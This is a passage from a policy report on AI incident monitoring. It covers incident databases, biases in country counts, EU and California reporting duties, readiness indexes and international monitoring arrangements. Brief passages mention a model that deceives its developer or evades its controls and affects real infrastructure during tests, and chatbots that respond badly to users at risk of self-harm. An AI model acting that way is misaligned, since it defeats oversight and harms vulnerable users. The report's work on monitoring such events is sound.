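Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and editors check them and combine reports about the same event. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Excluding the hazards reduces the OECD total from ten times the database's to about six times. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the OECD's wider search, duplicates, and general articles that describe a trend instead of an event.

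Mengesha and colleagues searched both lists for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, which came down to 3 cases after they removed duplicates and general articles. The AI Incident Database had 12 matches, 6 of which described individual people. The searches differed and the numbers are small, but on this subject the AI Incident Database, the shorter list, seems to have been at least as complete.

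Entries also differ enormously in size, but a count gives one person's death the same weight as a company's statement about many users. The database's matches rose from 2 for 2024 to 12 for 2025, while the estimated number of harmful conversations behind them rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries, one of which was about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

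The lists grow at different rates partly because software can process as much news as journalists write, while the database depends on its contributors' time. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that four named people had submitted about half of the database's 657 incidents by May 2024. Editors also add old events. The AI Incident Database (2026) describes 109 entries it added between February and April 2026, many about earlier events that its staff had missed. One editor had been searching news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans, so a jump in Balkan incidents in those months would be weak evidence of a change in AI incidents there.

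Press attention affects both lists. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. The OECD notes on its site that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That fits his explanation, although the share would also fall if news about AI products and investment grew faster than harm did. However, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that journalists cover individual failures less as AI becomes routine, and that this underreporting probably outweighs the extra attention.

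### Why counts cannot rank countries

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass before it reaches a list: someone notices the harm, recognises that AI was involved and makes a record, the record reaches a person willing to report it, the database finds the report, and the event fits the database's definition. Differences at each stage multiply. If 80% of one country's incidents passed each filter and 50% of another's did, 26% of the first country's incidents would reach the list, compared with fewer than 2% of the second's. The first country would appear about 17 times as dangerous even if both had the same number of incidents.

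Press freedom affects which incidents get recorded. Where the state controls newspapers, a story about a faulty police system may never appear, and the country will look safe. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that news-based databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. In the AIAAIC database, 47% of the entries that Agarwal and Nene examined in 2024 were about the United States alone, compared with 6% about China and 2% about India.

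The country label can mislead as well. On 2 December 2026, the OECD monitor listed a lawsuit in which the Dutch company Icecat accuses OpenAI of using its product database without permission to train ChatGPT. The monitor files the entry under the Netherlands, where Icecat is based, although an American company trained the model. A ranking based on these labels would therefore combine countries where AI causes harm with countries where people file complaints about it.

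Population and AI use are easier to adjust for. In this invented example, country A has ten times as many entries as country B.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in one year | 600 | 60 |
| Population | 60 million | 20 million |
| Entries per million residents | 10 | 3 |
| Share of residents who use AI | 50% | 10% |
| Entries per million users | 20 | 30 |

A has more than three times as many entries per resident as B, but B has 50% more per user. Differences in reporting could widen the per-user gap. If the monitor records one in five of A's incidents and one in twenty of B's, the true numbers are 3,000 and 1,200, or 100 per million users in A and 600 in B. Nobody knows the actual shares, but B has the higher rate per user unless the monitor records at least 1.5 times as large a share of incidents in B as in A. That seems unlikely, because B is poorer and has fewer reporters.

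The number of users is also a poor denominator for harms that can affect people who do not use AI, such as sexual deepfakes and arrests caused by false AI matches. Entries per resident are more informative for these harms. For driverless cars, the best denominator is distance, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses California's records of miles driven autonomously. For deepfakes, it uses the popularity of the main open-source tools on GitHub, which is a much weaker measure because most victims and many offenders have never visited the site.

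Mengesha and colleagues made such an adjustment for chatbots and self-harm in the United States. They estimated that, from 2024 to 2025, conversations in which users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Total harm therefore grew by two thirds, while the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%.

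A regulator would need both results, because the chatbots seem to have become safer per conversation while the number of people getting bad responses rose. But the evidence is weak. Both estimates use the same user numbers, so the fall in the share of bad responses comes entirely from OpenAI's own account of how its models improved, which the researchers applied to every chatbot. Their model gave a 59% chance that the rate of harm had fallen while use grew, a 10% chance that both had risen, and a 32% chance that the data were too uncertain to tell. They reached no classification for cyber attacks and deepfake scams, because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported.

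Comparing each country with its own past avoids some of these problems, because a bias that stays the same cancels out. If the monitor always records 5% of B's incidents, a rise from 60 entries to 90 means that incidents rose by 50%. But if better reporting raised the share recorded from 5% to 7.5% in the same year, the number of incidents did not change.

Some harms barely appear in any country's incident reports. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, explains that incident lists favour sudden and alarming events. A child's growing emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event for a journalist to report. Surveys and data from AI companies would be better sources for such harms.

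### A common form for incident reports

Authorities would depend less on the press if they received reports directly. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a form that any country could use. Its 29 fields were reduced from 88 candidates collected from four sources, which included incident lists and the OECD's portal for product recalls. Ten of the 29 appeared in at least three of the sources, and the other 19 filled gaps.

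Seven fields are mandatory: a title, a description, the link between the AI system and the event, information about the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. Several fields that an international monitor would need most are optional.

| Field | Mandatory? | Use in comparing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Severity, from "hazard" to "disaster" | Yes | Separates potential harm from actual harm |
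| Type of harm | Yes | Allows like-for-like counts |
| Date of first known occurrence | No | Puts the event in the right year and helps to find duplicates |
| Country | No | Allows any national count |
| Name and version of the AI system | No | Shows whether other countries use the same system |
| Amount of harm, such as deaths or losses | No | Distinguishes one injury from a thousand |
| Breadth of deployment, from pilot to several countries | No | Gives a rough idea of exposure |

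A short list of mandatory fields makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in, since a victim may not know which model a company used. But a report could then be complete without including when or where the event happened. Perset and colleagues allow national authorities to make more fields mandatory, so a monitor could ask every country to require at least the date, country and system.

The form also has no field for linking a report to earlier reports of the same event or fault. If two hospitals reported the same faulty update, their reports would count as two incidents unless someone noticed the similarity. The same problem inflates the OECD's count of news stories.

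The OECD plans to let the public submit reports to its monitor using this form, but says the process is still in development. Until it opens, the monitor's figures come from the news. National law, not the form, determines whether anyone must report and by when, and most countries in Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's study lack stable reporting arrangements.

### What developers must report by law

The EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law, also known as SB 53, contain the most developed duties.

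| | EU: high-risk AI systems | EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | California: frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers and, in some cases, deployers | Providers | Developers |
| What they report | Serious incidents, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury |
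| Deadline | 2 to 15 days | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Recipient | National authorities | The European Commission's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |

A 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, lets certain providers report incidents to the AI Office instead of national authorities. Schwab and colleagues point out that the act sets no fixed deadline for reporting incidents involving general-purpose models. The Code of Practice adds staged deadlines, but only for companies that sign it. Without a deadline, it is hard to show that a developer reported too late.

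California defines incidents more narrowly than the EU does. Its definition covers stolen or altered model weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. New York will apply the same definition from 2027, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). An earlier version of the New York law set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

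The same event could count as an incident in one jurisdiction but not in another. If an AI system wrongly rejected thousands of job applicants because of their ethnic origin, this could be a serious incident in the EU, because the AI Act's definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It would not be a critical safety incident in California, since nobody died, suffered physical injury or lost control of a frontier model. If the EU received 40 reports in a year and California received two, the difference would mostly reflect the definitions.

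The reports are also hard for outsiders to use. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's reports go to different parts of its system, that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them, and that California does not require public disclosure. An international monitor could ask the EU and California for yearly totals by type of harm.

### Events that the rules miss

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes international aviation rules that require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report AI near misses in any of the 20 jurisdictions they studied, which include the EU but not the United States or China. The EU's Code of Practice does define a near miss, but the developer decides whether the event seriously undermines its case that the model is acceptably safe. The developer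 then usually revises a safety document instead of filing an incident report.

Korea's voluntary guidance for financial firms is stricter, calling for a report to the supervisor when there is concern that a serious incident may occur. India's guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents, with no penalties for those who submit reports. A company is unlikely to report an embarrassing near miss to an authority that can fine it, so there is a good case for sending such reports to a separate body. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and another agency as one of the main design questions.

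People can record a near miss on the OECD's form as a "hazard" or "serious hazard". Those categories also include dangers that have not come close to causing harm, such as a newly discovered weakness. A country whose researchers publish many warnings could therefore seem to have more near misses than one whose researchers publish few.

Many small related events are even easier to miss. Suppose a faulty update to a medical transcription tool causes one mild dosing error in each of 300 clinics across 12 countries. No clinic has a serious incident, and no national authority sees more than a few dozen errors. EU rules address a similar problem in finance by requiring firms to add up IT incidents with the same root cause. Schwab and colleagues found no equivalent in the AI rules they examined, and no body responsible for comparing reports about different developers' models. If the same error came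 from three companies' tools, even a conscientious developer would see only its own share.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of AI agents that acted against real systems during tests. These events are harder to classify. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish between the two developers' cases. One developer's model got around its controls and affected real infrastructure, while the other developer had set up its test environments wrongly, so its models could reach outside systems. In the EU, either event would count as a serious incident only if it caused serious harm. In California, the model that evaded its controls comes closer to meeting the clause on deception, although that clause excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. A badly configured test in which nobody was hurt would probably not qualify.

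Britain's institute had no duty to report its 19 events under either law, because it tests models but does not develop or sell them. Incident lists based on news coverage could also undercount the events. Journalists might cover all 19 in a single story, which the OECD monitor could file as one hazard in one country, even though the developers' models are available in dozens of others.

### Warnings across borders

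Incident databases compiled from news reports are too slow for urgent warnings. Reports can take weeks or months to reach a database, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), and even the EU's legal reporting deadlines allow up to 15 days. People in 50 countries could install a dangerous update in that time.

Governments have a few existing or planned channels for warning one another. The OECD's recall portal gathers notices about unsafe products from 47 jurisdictions. It could carry a warning about a toy with a faulty AI chip, but would be less suited to a chatbot that its developer changes every week. The channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 gives other countries no right to receive its notices.

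The broadest recent promise to share alerts about serious incidents is in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026). The Call sets no deadlines, so a company could send an alert after a month and still claim to have kept its promise.

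To act on an alert, a health ministry would need to know which model and version failed, what the model was doing, and whether the fault could recur elsewhere. The OECD's form has fields for most of this, and the signatories could adopt it and make the system's name and version mandatory. They could also agree on what counts as a serious incident, since a company that followed California's definition would send far fewer alerts than one that followed the EU's.

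The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call. If one of Google's models failed in Brazil, the Call would not require Google or the US government to warn Canada, even though Canadians use the same model.

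## Comparing countries' rules and preparedness

Incident counts depend partly on whether a country has a way for people to report incidents. Researchers can check this directly, along with the country's other AI laws, institutions and procedures, because governments publish most of the evidence. Together, these findings describe the country's governance readiness.

Two studies from 2026 compared countries in different ways. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh graded 24 countries on their arrangements for frontier AI as of 31 August. Schwab and colleagues coded individual provisions on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, as of 30 July. They chose only jurisdictions without a frontier developer, which excluded the United States and China. France and Canada qualified because, by published estimates, Mistral AI and Cohere train their models with too little computing power to count as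 frontier developers. Thirteen countries appear in both studies.

### From public documents to a tier

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh built their index from 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. The questions are grouped into 22 indicators under six dimensions: institutions, technical safety and testing, verification and compliance, monitoring and response, accountability, and international cooperation. The index covers 24 countries, for a total of 3,120 answers. For each answer, the researchers recorded the source document, its date and web address, and the evidence, so another team could repeat the check.

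A legal duty counts as a "yes" only if it mentions AI, so a general duty to report cyber attacks does not qualify. Laws and institutions must have existed on 31 August 2026. Enforcement, exercises and published reports must date from January 2024 or later, and a new law is not itself evidence of enforcement.

Many indexes would then add up the yes answers. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh instead rate each indicator on five tiers, from S (highest) to D (lowest). Each tier has its own conditions, and a country gets the highest tier whose conditions it meets. The table applies the incident-reporting tiers to two invented countries.

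| Fact | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Official channel for reporting AI incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Legal duty to report them | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting covers near misses | No | Yes |
| Arrangements for passing reports to other institutions or the public | No | Yes |
| Published record of a specific incident that authorities received or handled | Yes | No |
| Official response to an incident in a public database | No | No |
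| Yes answers | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Tier | A | B |

Tier A requires a channel, a legal duty and a published case. X has all three, so it gets an A. Y has all the rules, including two that X lacks, but it gets a B because it has no published case. To reach tier S, X would also need arrangements for passing reports on, and either coverage of near misses or an official response to an incident in a public database.

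Favouring practice over paperwork makes sense, but a country that has had no AI incidents has no case to publish, so it cannot get above B for incident reporting however well it has prepared. The rule for emergency response handles this better because it accepts an exercise in place of a real incident. The lower tiers for incident reporting favour paperwork, because a country with a reporting page that nobody has ever used gets a B, while one whose regulator dealt with a real incident without a formal channel or duty gets a C.

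### What the tiers show

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe arrangements in tier S or A as "relatively stable". The table shows how many countries reached those tiers on seven of the indicators and the minimum required to reach them.

| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A, out of 24 | Minimum for tier A |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 | National AI standards, full participation in the international standards committee on AI, and one supporting arrangement |
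| Monitoring risk signals | 16 | A responsible body, an official risk report, and either regular reports or a public warning |
| Taking part in international mechanisms | 14 | Multilateral talks, the standards committee, and one other activity |
| Safety research | 11 | A national research body, a public report, and either dedicated funding or an official method |
| Cross-border notification and exercises | 7 | A multinational exercise with an AI scenario, and either a sharing agreement or a joint notice |
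| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 | A channel, a legal duty and a published case |
| Control over deployment | 5 | Power to suspend or withdraw a system, at least one use of such a power since 2024, and launch or safety requirements |

The third column matters as much as the second. Sixteen countries are rated as having stable monitoring of risk signals, but a country could qualify with one report and one public warning in 32 months. Seven are counted for cross-border notification. A country that has signed agreements to share information and regularly issues joint warnings still gets a B if it has never joined a multinational exercise, so some of the other 17 may well warn their neighbours.

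Countries have generally done more to set up institutions than to prepare for something going wrong. For institutions, 51% of grades are S or A, compared with 36% for verification and compliance and 27% for accountability. High-income countries did better overall, and the other two income groups were about level with each other. But the lowest group contains only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, so its average is weak evidence about poorer countries. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also chose countries partly based on how much public information was available, so the 24 probably publish more than most. Preparedness in the rest of the world could be worse or just harder to assess.

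### Who chose the questions

The World Internet Conference, which published the index, is based in Beijing, and China is one of the 24 countries graded. Zeng works at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Ó hÉigeartaigh at the University of Cambridge. Everyone in the writing group came from the conference or from Chinese research institutions. Contributors included Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, the British Standards Institution and the safety organisation SaferAI.

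This doesn't show that the grading was unfair. The conditions for every tier are public, and anyone who doubts a grade can look for the documents. The choice of questions is harder to check. Several indicators give credit for registering AI systems or getting approval before launch, which suits governments that control technology centrally. Another has "media oversight" in its title, but its five facts concern public consultation, official replies to comments, risk advisories, AI education and complaint channels, so a country that censored its newspapers could still get the top tier.

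*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) starts from human rights. Its 38 indicators include the rule of law, access to public information and the work of civil society groups, and a government loses points for deploying AI systems that it classes as an unacceptable risk. A country could do well on this index and badly on one with a different starting point, without a factual error in either.

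Schwab and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. They took their definitions and thresholds partly from the EU's AI Act, the OECD and the G7, which they say partly explains why the EU covers their framework most completely.

### Coding the law provision by provision

Schwab and colleagues looked for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, testing and verification, prohibitions and the monitoring to enforce them, and reporting serious incidents. They worked from original legal texts and official guidance rather than summaries or news reports, and used the same search terms for every jurisdiction, translated into the language of the source. An outside expert then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. They identified 382 provisions in 101 documents.

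They also recorded a "confirmed absence" when a completed search turned up nothing in one of the areas, and they marked unfinished searches as uncertain. The database has 205 confirmed absences. South Africa had no relevant provisions because the government withdrew its only candidate, a draft national AI policy, in April 2026. If its entries were blank, a reader could not tell South Africa from a country that nobody had checked.

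A confirmed absence can still be wrong, for example because the team relied on AI-assisted translation and expert checks for documents in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's "no" means only that they found no evidence in the sources they list, so a country with an unpublished emergency plan would get a "no". Neither study covers military AI.

A finding that a country lacks an arrangement is more reliable when the arrangement is rare. Suppose a search finds nine out of ten arrangements that exist. If 20 of 100 countries have a duty to report AI incidents, the search finds 18 of them and records 82 countries without one, of which only 2 are wrong. If 90 of the 100 countries have a national AI strategy, the search finds 81 and records 19 without one, of which 9, or almost half, are wrong. In Schwab and colleagues' data, incident reporting is an example of a rare arrangement,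 with 27 provisions and 78 confirmed absences.

Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22%) are in binding law that is in force. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, and ten of the 20 jurisdictions have none. The total number of provisions is a poor guide to how many are binding.

| Country | Provisions | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44 | 12 |
| Japan | 25 | 0 |
| India | 20 | 1 |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 |
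| Israel | 8 | 0 |
| South Africa | 0 | 0 |

Britain has nearly three times as many provisions as South Korea. But all 12 of its binding provisions are in two acts, on online safety and on crime and policing, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model, while some of South Korea's do. Drafting style also affects the totals, because the researchers usually created one record for each section of a document. A government that splits a rule into five short sections would seem to have five times as many rules as one that puts it in a single section.

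Even a binding duty can be hard to classify. Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding duty for model developers to evaluate their models, but their chapter on evaluation lists an article of South Korea's AI law as a binding evaluation provision that applies to developers. How that article is classified determines whether the EU is the only jurisdiction with such a duty.

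### The same answer for different rules

Yes-or-no comparisons make countries' rules look more alike than they are. The EU and South Korea would both get a "yes" for binding obligations on general-purpose models. But South Korea's threshold of 10^26 computing operations is ten times the EU's threshold for extra duties, and South Korea also requires that a model be state of the art and meet a test of severity. A model could therefore be subject to the EU's extra duties but not to South Korea's.

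The two studies also treat unfinished laws differently. Schwab and colleagues put bills in a separate category, which contains Chile's only entry. Chile's AI bill has been before the legislature since 2024, and two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect it to go further in its present form. Under Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's rule for laws and policies, a bill before the legislature is enough for tier B, and a country would reach tier A if a regulator had also opened an investigation into one AI product. Chile is not among their 24 countries, but any country in its position could be rated as having "relatively stable" arrangements because of a stalled bill.

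Comparisons also differ in whether they count EU law as part of a member state's rules. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh count EU regulations for France, Germany and Italy because those regulations apply there directly. Schwab and colleagues list France and Germany by their domestic rules and map EU law separately.

| Area | France's own rules | Germany's own rules | EU law, which applies in both |
|---|---|---|---|
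| Assessing systemic risk | Yes | None | Yes |
| Testing and verification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | None | None | Yes |

France and Germany together have 15 provisions of their own, none of which is a binding AI law that imposes duties on general-purpose models. A comparison of the rules that protect people in France should include EU law, but a comparison of what the country itself has prepared should exclude it, because otherwise every member state would get separate credit for the same regulation. An index of all 27 members that counted EU law as national would mostly measure EU membership.

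The opposite problem arises in federal countries. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh may count state or provincial rules, with a note about where they apply. A law in one American state can then lead to a "yes" for the whole United States, even though it doesn't cover most Americans.

### Published rules and working practice

Laws and guidance do not show how officials use them. Eleven of the jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' study have a body that tests AI models, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, can publish a worrying result but cannot order a developer to change the model. A table column for "has a safety institute" would not show this difference.

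Documents that look weak can also put pressure on companies. None of Japan's 25 provisions is in binding law, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. Companies in Chile at first resisted the consumer agency's recommendation on AI transparency, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. The 22% figure therefore understates the pressure on companies in some countries.

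The researchers learned about these cases from interviews and expert reviews, and they acknowledge that they could not have found them with their method. Any index compiled from documents alone has this serious limitation. Interviews in every country would help, but they cost much more and are harder for another team to repeat.

### Assessments in which governments take part

The OECD applied its maturity model for emerging critical risks, which include AI, to four countries. The model divides the work into seven steps, from spotting new risks to carrying out recommendations, and describes five levels of maturity for each: nascent, progressing, established, leading and pioneering. OECD staff matched each country to the levels using documents, a questionnaire and interviews with officials, who know about plans and failures that never appear on public websites.

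| Country | Strength | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Structured search for new risks, with public consultation | No regular exercises for emerging risks |
| Israel | One national threat assessment and regular exercises | Matching recommendations with enough money and detailed plans |
| South Korea | Twice-yearly analysis that feeds into national plans | No formal method across government for ranking recommendations |
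| United States (Department of Homeland Security) | Work with states, cities and companies | No direct route from risk assessment to budgets |

Interviews with officials can provide information that would not appear in a statute. The finding about Irish exercises came from an interview, and an American official told the OECD that leaders may be reluctant to take responsibility for a new risk without extra resources. But officials may also describe their own system too favorably, and the more flattering findings come from the same kind of interview.

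The OECD calls the model a starting point and wants versions that suit different political systems. This matters most for the United States, where power is spread across many agencies and levels of government. The model treats a unified process as a sign of maturity, so a federal country may score lower partly because of its constitution.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, gives governments a larger role. Its member states asked for a tool to help them identify where they stood on a "readiness trajectory", and UNESCO launched one in December 2022. The tool assesses a country's law, society and culture, science and education, economy, and technical infrastructure. The *Readiness assessment methodology* divides the work between UNESCO staff and the country, and includes a national consultation. By November 2025, assessments were under way in more than 70 countries,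 according to UNESCO (2025).

India's government was closely involved in the country's AI readiness assessment. UNESCO prepared the report with a law firm and the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, and consulted more than 600 people from government, universities, business and civil society. UNESCO and India's electronics and IT ministry launched the report jointly (Digital Watch, *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*, 2026).

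Assessments that involve governments can still reveal weaknesses. Cambodia's report, which a Cambodian contact point added to the OECD's policy database, states that the country has no finished national AI strategy. Kenya's assessment found that 17% of people in rural areas were connected to the internet, compared with 44% in towns. Chile's described poor coordination between ministries on data sharing, which would be difficult to learn from published laws. Governments may be candid partly because they can benefit from admitting gaps, which UNESCO uses to decide what support to offer, whereas a public ranking would give them a reason to hide those gaps.

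UNESCO's assessments are less useful for comparing countries' defences against dangerous models. They evaluate whether a country can benefit from AI and govern it ethically, so they cover topics such as research spending and digital skills. An organisation could still use the same procedure to ask governments about incident reporting or emergency powers.

Independent indexes also draw on what governments report about themselves. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh list the OECD's policy database among their sources for national strategies and coordinating bodies, and Schwab and colleagues began their searches there. Both studies based their judgements on original documents, so a false entry in the database should not affect their results. A missing entry is more likely to cause errors, because researchers with limited time may never learn that the document exists.

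### One score or many grades

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh choose not to combine their tiers into a score for each country. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) does combine its results, giving its five dimensions equal weight and then applying the penalty for a government's own use of unacceptable AI. One of the five is trust and safety, which covers security, impact assessments and remedies for people harmed by AI.

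Suppose country X scores 60 out of 100 in each of five dimensions, while country Y scores 75 in four and zero in trust and safety. Both average 60, which hides Y's lack of protection in the area that matters most when something goes wrong. The index also includes measures such as the share of low-carbon energy and the affordability of phones and computers. These belong in a broad definition of responsible AI, but they can raise the score of a country that is poorly prepared for a dangerous model.

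There are still good reasons to publish an overall score. Adeleke and colleagues want their index to encourage accountability, and a minister whose country has dropped ten places has to answer questions about it. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh give 24 countries a total of 528 separate grades, which few ministers will read. Even without a published score, a newspaper could easily give each tier a number and add them up.

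A compromise is to group the grades by type of risk. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh match five kinds of risk with the indicators most relevant to each. For attacks on critical systems and failures in them, they choose independent verification, registers and audits of AI systems, and emergency response. An energy minister could check those three grades out of 22, and a good grade for AI education would not offset a missing emergency plan, as it could in an average.

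### Why measure readiness at all

Readiness is not the same as safety, but the main argument for measuring it is that people can observe it. Experts in the Australian survey disagreed widely about the chance of a harmful loss of control, and they can't settle that by looking something up, whereas researchers can check whether Australia requires companies to report AI incidents by reading the law.

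Governments can also change their readiness. A health minister can set up a reporting channel within months but cannot decide how capable next year's models will be. The published conditions for each tier are close to a list of things to do. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh plan to repeat their work every year. If they keep the conditions the same, a move from C to A will reflect a specific change in that country.

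Nobody has shown that countries with better preparedness grades suffer less harm from AI. Some measures could be useless, and governments might adopt them because an index counts them. Comparing grades with incident counts would not settle the question, because countries with good reporting channels record more incidents.

A fairer test would compare how several countries handled the same event. If a faulty model update reached 20 countries on the same day, researchers could measure how long each took to notice the fault, warn users and restore services. If countries with a B or C for emergency response did as well as those with an A, the conditions for the tiers would need rewriting.

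## How separate national evidence is combined into one picture

Comparing how 20 countries handled the same faulty update requires records from all 20 in one place. Adding up national ratings would not be enough, because the combined risk also depends on whether the countries' systems would fail together. Suppose each of 20 countries reports a 5% chance that an AI failure will shut down its hospitals next year. If the countries use separate systems that fail independently, the chance of a shutdown in at least one country is 64% (1 − 0.95^20), and there is almost no chance of a shutdown in all 20. If they all rely on one model and would fail together, the chance of any shutdown is 5%, but it would affect all 20 countries at once and none could help the others.

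The 20 national reports would look identical whether the countries used the same model or different ones, and the expected number of countries affected would be one in both cases. A reader can tell the cases apart only by knowing which model each country uses. Some organisation therefore has to hold information from many countries, but governments could still collect and judge much of it themselves.

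### Four ways to divide the work

In The Global Observatory, Fournier-Tombs identifies four arrangements the UN has used to monitor risks, which differ in who collects the data and who analyses them.

| Arrangement | Working example | Cost to the international body | Coverage | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It assesses the world as a whole | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | One large assessment | Global, with little detail on single countries | Good between regions, where evidence exists |
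| It assesses each country | Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, for hunger | High | The countries it can reach | Good, because one method applies to all |
| Countries assess themselves and report to it | World Health Organization, for epidemics | Low, because governments do most of the work | Potentially every member, but with late and missing reports | Varies with the quality of the reports |
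| It supplies data and countries judge | World Bank's Climate Change Knowledge Portal | Low to moderate | Wherever data exist | Good for the data, poor for the judgements |

A single global assessment suits dangers that cross borders. It could establish that a new model helps criminals write malware, which is true wherever they use it. But it would provide little evidence on whether hospitals in Ghana have fixed the flaws that such malware exploits.

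Assessing each country separately fills that gap. The hunger classification places areas on a five-step scale, and a rating above a set level can trigger aid. The European Commission's INFORM Risk tool also rates countries and produces a global index every year. The drawback is the labour this takes. If one AI assessment took four people three months, or one person-year, covering all 193 UN members annually would need 193 staff. Spreading the work over three years would cut that to about 64, but some ratings would be three years old.

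If governments wrote the assessments and central staff spent two weeks checking each one, the international body would need only eight or nine people. The rest of the cost would fall on governments, including those least able to pay. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in November 2026 that high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. A government without a team has little to report, and readers could mistake its lack of reports for safety.

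Self-assessments also need a common method and some outside check on their accuracy. Jackson and colleagues point out that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling by AI developers without defining the term. If governments filled in an international form with the same undefined requirement, nobody could combine their estimates.

When countries are given data to judge for themselves, two governments can rate the danger differently from the same incident figures because their scales differ. Fournier-Tombs does not weigh the merits of this arrangement, but it works best as a foundation for the others, since a shared data set at least shows whether governments disagree about the facts.

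The four arrangements can coexist. Fournier-Tombs expected the UN's scientific panel to begin with a world assessment and perhaps add national ones later. She also advised the panel to make its early findings measurable, so that later reports could show change.

### Where existing work on AI fits

| Arrangement | Closest AI example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| World assessment | *International AI Safety Report*; UN scientific panel | Few findings about individual countries |
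| Outside assessment of each country | Researchers' readiness indexes; UNESCO's readiness assessments, done with governments | Measure preparation, not danger |
| Self-assessment and reporting | State reports under the Council of Europe's AI convention | No report is due yet |
| Data for countries to use | The OECD's incident monitor and policy database | Depend on news coverage and on what governments submit |

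Companies write the G7's Hiroshima reports, although the reports resemble government self-assessments. The two world assessments are the most developed entries in the table, and the state reports are the only ones a treaty requires.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among those that signed that day. Eleven non-members, including the United States and Japan, helped negotiate the text, but China did not. A state that signs is not bound until it ratifies. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

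The parties must identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each party may apply the convention's obligations directly or take other suitable measures. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and the convention does not cover most research on systems not yet in use.

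Each party to the convention must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The convention could not have taken effect before January 2025, even if five states had ratified it on the first day, so no report could be due before January 2027. The reports will describe what governments have done to apply the convention, which is closer to governance readiness than to risk.

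The conference of the parties decides the format of the reports, which is probably the convention's most useful feature for monitoring. The conference could require every government to state how many serious AI incidents its authorities recorded, by type of harm, and which definition they used. If it asked only for a general description, the reports would probably be as hard to compare as the first Hiroshima reports.

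### The International AI Safety Report

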